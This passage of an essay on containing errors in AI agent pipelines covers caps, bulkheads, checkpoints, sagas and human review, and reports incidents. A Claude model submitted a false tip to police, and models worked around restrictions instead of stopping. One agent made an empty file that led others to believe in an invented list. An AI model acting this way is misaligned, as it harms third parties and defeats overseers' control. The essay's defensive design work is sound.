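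A fallback needs its own tests and its own label because it runs rarely and few people know what its output should look like. Wu's system, for example, sent out leftover headings for weeks. If simple code can handle every figure, the team should ask why they use a model for this.

### Failing closed or failing open

*Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examines when a financial institution's customer service software should hold back a request. A model reads the customer's request and proposes one service, such as account analysis, and one object, such as a particular fund. Ordinary code then checks the proposal against a list of rules and a register of valid objects. If the proposal passes, the code sends the request to the service. Otherwise it asks the customer for clarification, postpones the request, hands it to a person or rejects it. The model also lists alternatives,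 but the code never tries them after blocking the first choice, because doing so could let the model's ranking bypass the rules.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model, the system sent none of the 166 requests that it should have held back, and held back one of the 114 that it should have sent. With zero errors in 166 cases, the true rate of wrongly sent requests could still be as high as 1.8% at 95% confidence. The zero also follows partly from the test's design, because the rules that the code enforces also determined the right answers. The cases were synthetic, although three engineers from the institution reviewed them.

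A single model call that was given the same rules and made the decision itself did about as well. It wrongly sent one request and wrongly held back two. When the rules were left out altogether, 127 of the 166 requests were wrongly sent. On the 200 main test cases, the single call chose the right outcome 95.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the system with separate code (p = 0.344). On 40 pairs of identical requests that differed in one condition, such as the customer's permission, the single call got all 40 pairs right and the system with separate code got 37. A better reason to enforce the rules in code is that an engineer can rerun any decision and see which rule produced it.

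A system that fails closed can also block too much. When Cao and colleagues disabled the component that matches names to registered objects, the system sent nothing it should have blocked, but it also blocked all 22 valid requests in that test. A team that counted only the errors that got through would have given this version a perfect score.

The study counts both kinds of error but doesn't put a price on them, and the choice depends on the price. If a check gives no answer, letting the output through costs q·L on average, where q is the chance that it is wrong and L is the loss if it is. Holding it costs D, the cost of the delay. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when

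q·L > D

Suppose 2% of figures are wrong and a delay costs $5. In the earlier placement example, an extraction error cost $200 in an internal draft and $2,000 in a report to investors. The expected loss for the draft is $4, less than the cost of a delay, so the draft should go through with an "unverified" label. The expected loss for the investor report is $40, so it should wait.

An outage changes both the expected cost of errors and the cost of delay. Filings that crash a verifier are often unusual, so probably more than 2% of their figures are wrong. The cost of delay grows with time, and at $5 an hour it matches the expected cost of errors in the investor report after eight hours. A pipeline that fails closed should therefore have a deadline after which a person decides whether to keep waiting.

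### Limits that need no detection

A breaker can respond only to failures that a verifier has noticed. A cap works even when nobody has noticed anything.

Take an agent that may issue at most 50 refunds an hour. If a fault makes it approve every request and the team needs two hours to detect this, at most 100 wrong refunds go out. In general, the loss is at most

r·t·m

where r is the cap per hour, t is the number of hours until somebody stops the flow, and m is the largest loss that one action can cause. With a limit of $200 per refund, the worst case is $20,000. Without such a limit, a single refund of $100,000 would satisfy the hourly cap.

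If a cap of 50 refunds an hour resets on the hour, a fault that starts at 10:55 can produce 50 refunds before 11:00, 50 in the next hour and 50 just after 12:00, which makes 150 in less than two hours. Applying the cap to any 60 consecutive minutes limits the total to 100 over the same period. All copies of the agent also have to share one count, since ten copies with separate caps could issue 500 refunds an hour.

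A silent failure will probably take longer than two hours to detect. Those in Paul and Nandy's collection took 4.2 days on average, long enough for 5,040 refunds at 50 an hour. Adding a cap of 200 refunds in any 24 hours would reduce the maximum over that period to 1,000.

Caps also block correct actions when demand is high. If justified refund requests arrive at random and average 30 an hour, they would exceed the cap in only about one hour in 3,400. But a defective product could bring in hundreds of justified requests at once. The agent should queue refunds above the cap and alert someone, rather than reject them.

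A team can also cap spending on model calls, the number of database rows that one operation may change, and the number of agents running at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend limits on how many agents one agent can have running, how often agents call outside services, and how many resources they use. These limits matter when somebody stops a coordinating agent but not the agents it started, which can then keep running with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues also recommend a shutdown signal that each agent passes to the agents it started, and a time limit after which every agent stops.

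Bulkheads are the walls that divide a ship's hull into compartments so that one leak doesn't flood them all. In software, a bulkhead gives each customer, tool or stage its own memory, connections and quota of requests, so a runaway job can use up only its own share. In Paul and Nandy's test, this kind of separation cut the share of affected requests from 78% to 28%. Bulkheads are less useful against a false figure, because the pipeline is supposed to carry figures from one compartment to the next.

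Narrow permissions limit the kinds of damage a stage can do. An extraction stage only needs to read filings and write to one table, and if it has no access to the payment system, it can't pay anyone by mistake. However, it could still request a payment from an agent that has access. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an agent uses its permission on behalf of another that lacks it. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent delegating work hand over only the permissions the task needs, and that the system check authorisation again before every privileged action.

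Staged release limits the damage from a team's own changes. For example, a new prompt might make half of all figures wrong. If the team tries it on only 5% of the day's 1,000 figures, 25 come out wrong and about six get past the gate, compared with 125 getting past in a full release. The gate would also block about 19 of the 50 trial figures, when it normally blocks fewer than one in 50, so the fault would be obvious. Staged release doesn't help when a model provider changes its model for every request at once.

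### Why the stop has to be outside the agent

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted an invented tip through the police's form. The tip claimed a sighting of someone who matched the description, but the website gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

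The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found that their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The barrier that worked was therefore the recipient's spam filter. The police said the tip took two months to detect and report, and called that delay "unacceptable".

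Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Because a list of forbidden actions allows anything its writer didn't think of, it is safer to list the permitted actions and block everything else. If the software around the model had allowed it only to read pages, the tip would not have reached the police.

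Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

An agent that has learned to finish tasks may look for a way around an open breaker, whereas conventional software usually returns an error or waits, as its programmer decided in advance. If the stop is only an instruction in the agent's prompt, it depends on the agent to follow it, and the agent may be the part that has failed. The stop therefore has to be in separate code that every action passes through and that holds the passwords and network connections. For the same reason, the agent must not be able to reset its breaker, raise its caps or edit its log.

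Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stop of this kind for the company's test environments. A classifier checks for attempts to escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags one, the system blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because an agent that receives only a refusal can try again, and repeated attempts make it more likely that one will get past the classifier, just as retries do with a gate.

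After the findings it published in October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these", as Bot Mutiny reported. Like a fuse, this stops harmless evaluations along with risky ones. That may seem excessive given that Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but finding little harm so far is weak evidence that little occurred, since a false tip took 81 days to come to light and reach the police.

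### Finding everything built on the error

Once somebody discovers that the cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion and not $71.2 billion, correcting that one figure isn't enough. A program has to find everything that depends on it:

```
affected = {the wrong output}

repeat until a full pass adds nothing:
    for each stored item outside affected:
        if affected contains any of its inputs:
            add the item to affected

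correct the wrong output
for each other item in affected, oldest first:
    if any of its inputs has changed: recompute it
```

In the financial pipeline, the search finds the 8.3% rise, the sentence about supply chains, the report, and any later comparison that used the stored cost. The last condition saves work because, if a company's credit rating is the same after the correction, the program doesn't have to redo anything that depends only on the rating.

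Finding the affected work requires provenance labels that list each item's inputs. Without them, the team has to suspect everything the pipeline produced after the error. Speed also matters because affected work accumulates until the error is corrected, as Xie and colleagues found when they corrected a planted claim at later and later steps.

An incident that Reid and colleagues describe shows why removing the original error may not be enough. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, spending more than eight hours each, even though people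 repeatedly told them there was no list. Deleting o3's original message would have left the file in place, but a label giving the file's creator and source would have shown that it was empty and made by an agent.

### Checkpoints and replay

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a pipeline's state. After an error, a team can restore the last checkpoint saved before it and rerun the later stages, which is called replay. If the extraction stage read the filing correctly and the analysis stage made the mistake, the replay can start from the saved extraction. For the false cost, the replay has to start from the filing.

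The hard part is knowing which checkpoint is good. One of Wu's silent incidents went unnoticed for 60 days, so a system that kept checkpoints for only 30 days would have had no clean one left. A team should keep checkpoints for longer than its slowest errors take to surface, and test the restored state with canary inputs before resuming the pipeline.

Replay can create new errors. A language model may write different text the second time, even in paragraphs that were correct, so the pipeline should reuse the saved outputs of unaffected stages and rerun only the affected ones. Cao and colleagues' system stores the model's accepted proposal for each request, so engineers can rerun the rules without calling the model again. Replay can also repeat a payment or an email. To prevent this, engineers usually give every action a unique number, and the receiving system ignores any number it has already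 processed.

As with a retry, a replay helps only once the team has fixed whatever caused the error.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't bring back money or unsend a report. Database researchers faced a related problem with long-running jobs, where locking all the data until the end was impractical. Garcia-Molina and Salem's *Sagas* (1987) splits such a job into steps T₁ to Tₙ and pairs the steps with compensating actions C₁, C₂ and so on. If the fourth step fails, the system runs C₃, then C₂, then C₁. A travel agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't get a conference ticket would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

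Compensation rarely reverses an action completely. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee. A company can send investors a correction, but this doesn't undo the share sales that the false report caused.

The order of the steps therefore matters. Suppose a job emails a report to investors, saves it in a database and submits it to a regulator's system, which rejects 4% of reports. Correcting the email costs $500 and restoring the database costs $1. Sending the email only after the regulator's system has accepted the report, instead of first, reduces the average cost of compensation from about $20 per report (0.04 × $501) to $0.04 (0.04 × $1).

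*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied the pattern to groups of agents that plan together. The system records the state and the dependencies between steps, uses separate agents to validate results, and runs compensating actions after a failure. In planning problems, it handled interdependent constraints and disruptions to the plan better than language models working alone. These were planning exercises, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would cancel real bookings or recover real payments.

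A saga starts compensating when a step fails visibly. If the failure is silent, compensation may start days later, after other jobs have used the result. They can do this because a saga doesn't hide its intermediate results while it runs. In an AI pipeline, the team has to search for everything derived from the error, then choose a compensating action for each item that has left the system.

### How often agents recover

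Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, measured how often an agent gets back on track during a task. Their system, also called Sentry, runs alongside the agent and checks its current action and last five steps. If the action is invalid, Sentry prompts the agent for a valid one. If the agent is stuck in a loop or its reasoning doesn't match what it has observed, Sentry gives it advice, including up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. Sentry then checks the next ten steps to judge whether the problem has gone, and saves a new lesson only if it has.

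When the small model Qwen3.5-9B ran both the agent and Sentry, Sentry resolved 81.7% of 939 detected failures. It resolved 92.6% of invalid actions, 70.2% of failures in reasoning and 64.0% of failures to make progress, so more than half of the failures must have been invalid actions, which are the easiest to detect and repair. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming tasks, Sentry resolved only 34.0% of failures to make progress.

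Some of these agents would have recovered without help. Ji and colleagues tested this by copying the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry gave advice, then letting one copy receive the advice while the other continued without it. Of the copies with advice, 60.5% recovered, compared with 33.5% of those without. The copy with advice got a better final score in 74 pairs, the same score in 101 and a worse one in 25. This is the best evidence in the study because both copies started from the same situation. It is weakened by the use of Sentry's own verifier to judge the recoveries, though human annotators agreed with those judgements in 81.8% of 99 cases.

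The effect on complete tasks was also substantial, although the agent still failed most of the programming tasks.

| Test | Measure | Agent alone | With Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Average reward (0 to 1) | 0.170 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld | Checks passed | 25.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Issues resolved | 20% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay | Steps completed | 42.0% | 73.6% |

Intervening at the wrong time can make an agent perform worse. When Sentry gave advice without first checking whether the agent needed it, the average reward on WebShop fell to 0.136, below what the agent earned alone. Ji and colleagues also tested four other systems that intervene during a task. In five of 16 comparisons, the agent did slightly worse with the added system than alone, though some of these differences were within the normal variation between runs.

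The recovery rates exclude failures that Sentry didn't detect. For example, an incorrect cost of $71.2 billion is still a valid output, and copying it once isn't a loop. Sentry might detect that the figure contradicts the filing if the agent had read the filing within the last five steps, but not if an earlier stage had supplied the figure.

### Human approval as the last barrier

Many pipelines require a person to approve an action before it takes effect. The reviewer needs to see the source as well as the output. Someone who sees only the finished report can't check it against the source, and neither could the review stage that approved the 8.3% rise.

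The other difficulty is volume. The hypothetical gate releases 985 figures a day, and checking them at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. Only five of the figures are wrong, so a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.5% of the time.

Reid and colleagues say that reviewers under such conditions tend to trust automated output too much and stop forming their own view (automation bias). Repeated requests also tend to wear down their attention until they approve by reflex, and eventually they may lose the skill to judge the work at all. In medicine, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these overrides were justified, so the rates can't show how many were careless.

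An approval rate has the same limitation. If 99.5% of figures are right, a perfect reviewer and one who approves everything unread have nearly the same approval rate. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the items for approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. The number of planted errors has to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 has an estimated detection rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%.

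They also recommend a maximum workload per reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Low-risk, reversible actions can go through automatically. If only 20 of the 985 figures lead to payments, one person could spend more than 20 minutes on each. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back its work, because someone who can only click "approve" or "reject" can't contain an error that has already spread.

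Human approval is worth requiring for a small number of irreversible actions, but it is a poor substitute for a gate on routine output. A team should treat it as a verifier with its own probability of letting errors through.

### What OWASP and AWS recommend

The OWASP Foundation, a security non-profit, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Item ASI08 covers cascading failures, in which one fault spreads across agents and causes wider harm. It recommends isolating agents from each other, giving them short-lived permissions for single tasks, and enforcing policy outside the planning agent. It also calls for human review of high-risk outputs, rate limits, quotas, and circuit breakers between planning and execution. It suggests replaying recorded agent actions in an isolated copy of the system before expanding what the agents may do. The item describes attack scenarios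 but doesn't measure how much each defence reduces the damage.

The AWS guidance on automated response and recovery is more specific about circuit breakers, but its thresholds are examples, not experimental results. Both documents are useful checklists, though a team has to work out its own limits.

A company can also use the loss formula to set a cap on refunds per hour. If it can bear a loss of $10,000, needs two hours to detect a fault and limits each refund to $200, it can allow 25 refunds an hour. That cap is too low if the company normally issues 30 legitimate refunds an hour. To raise it to 30, the company would have to detect faults within an hour and 40 minutes, lower the limit per refund to about $166, or accept a larger loss. A cap of 30 would still leave no room for a busy hour.
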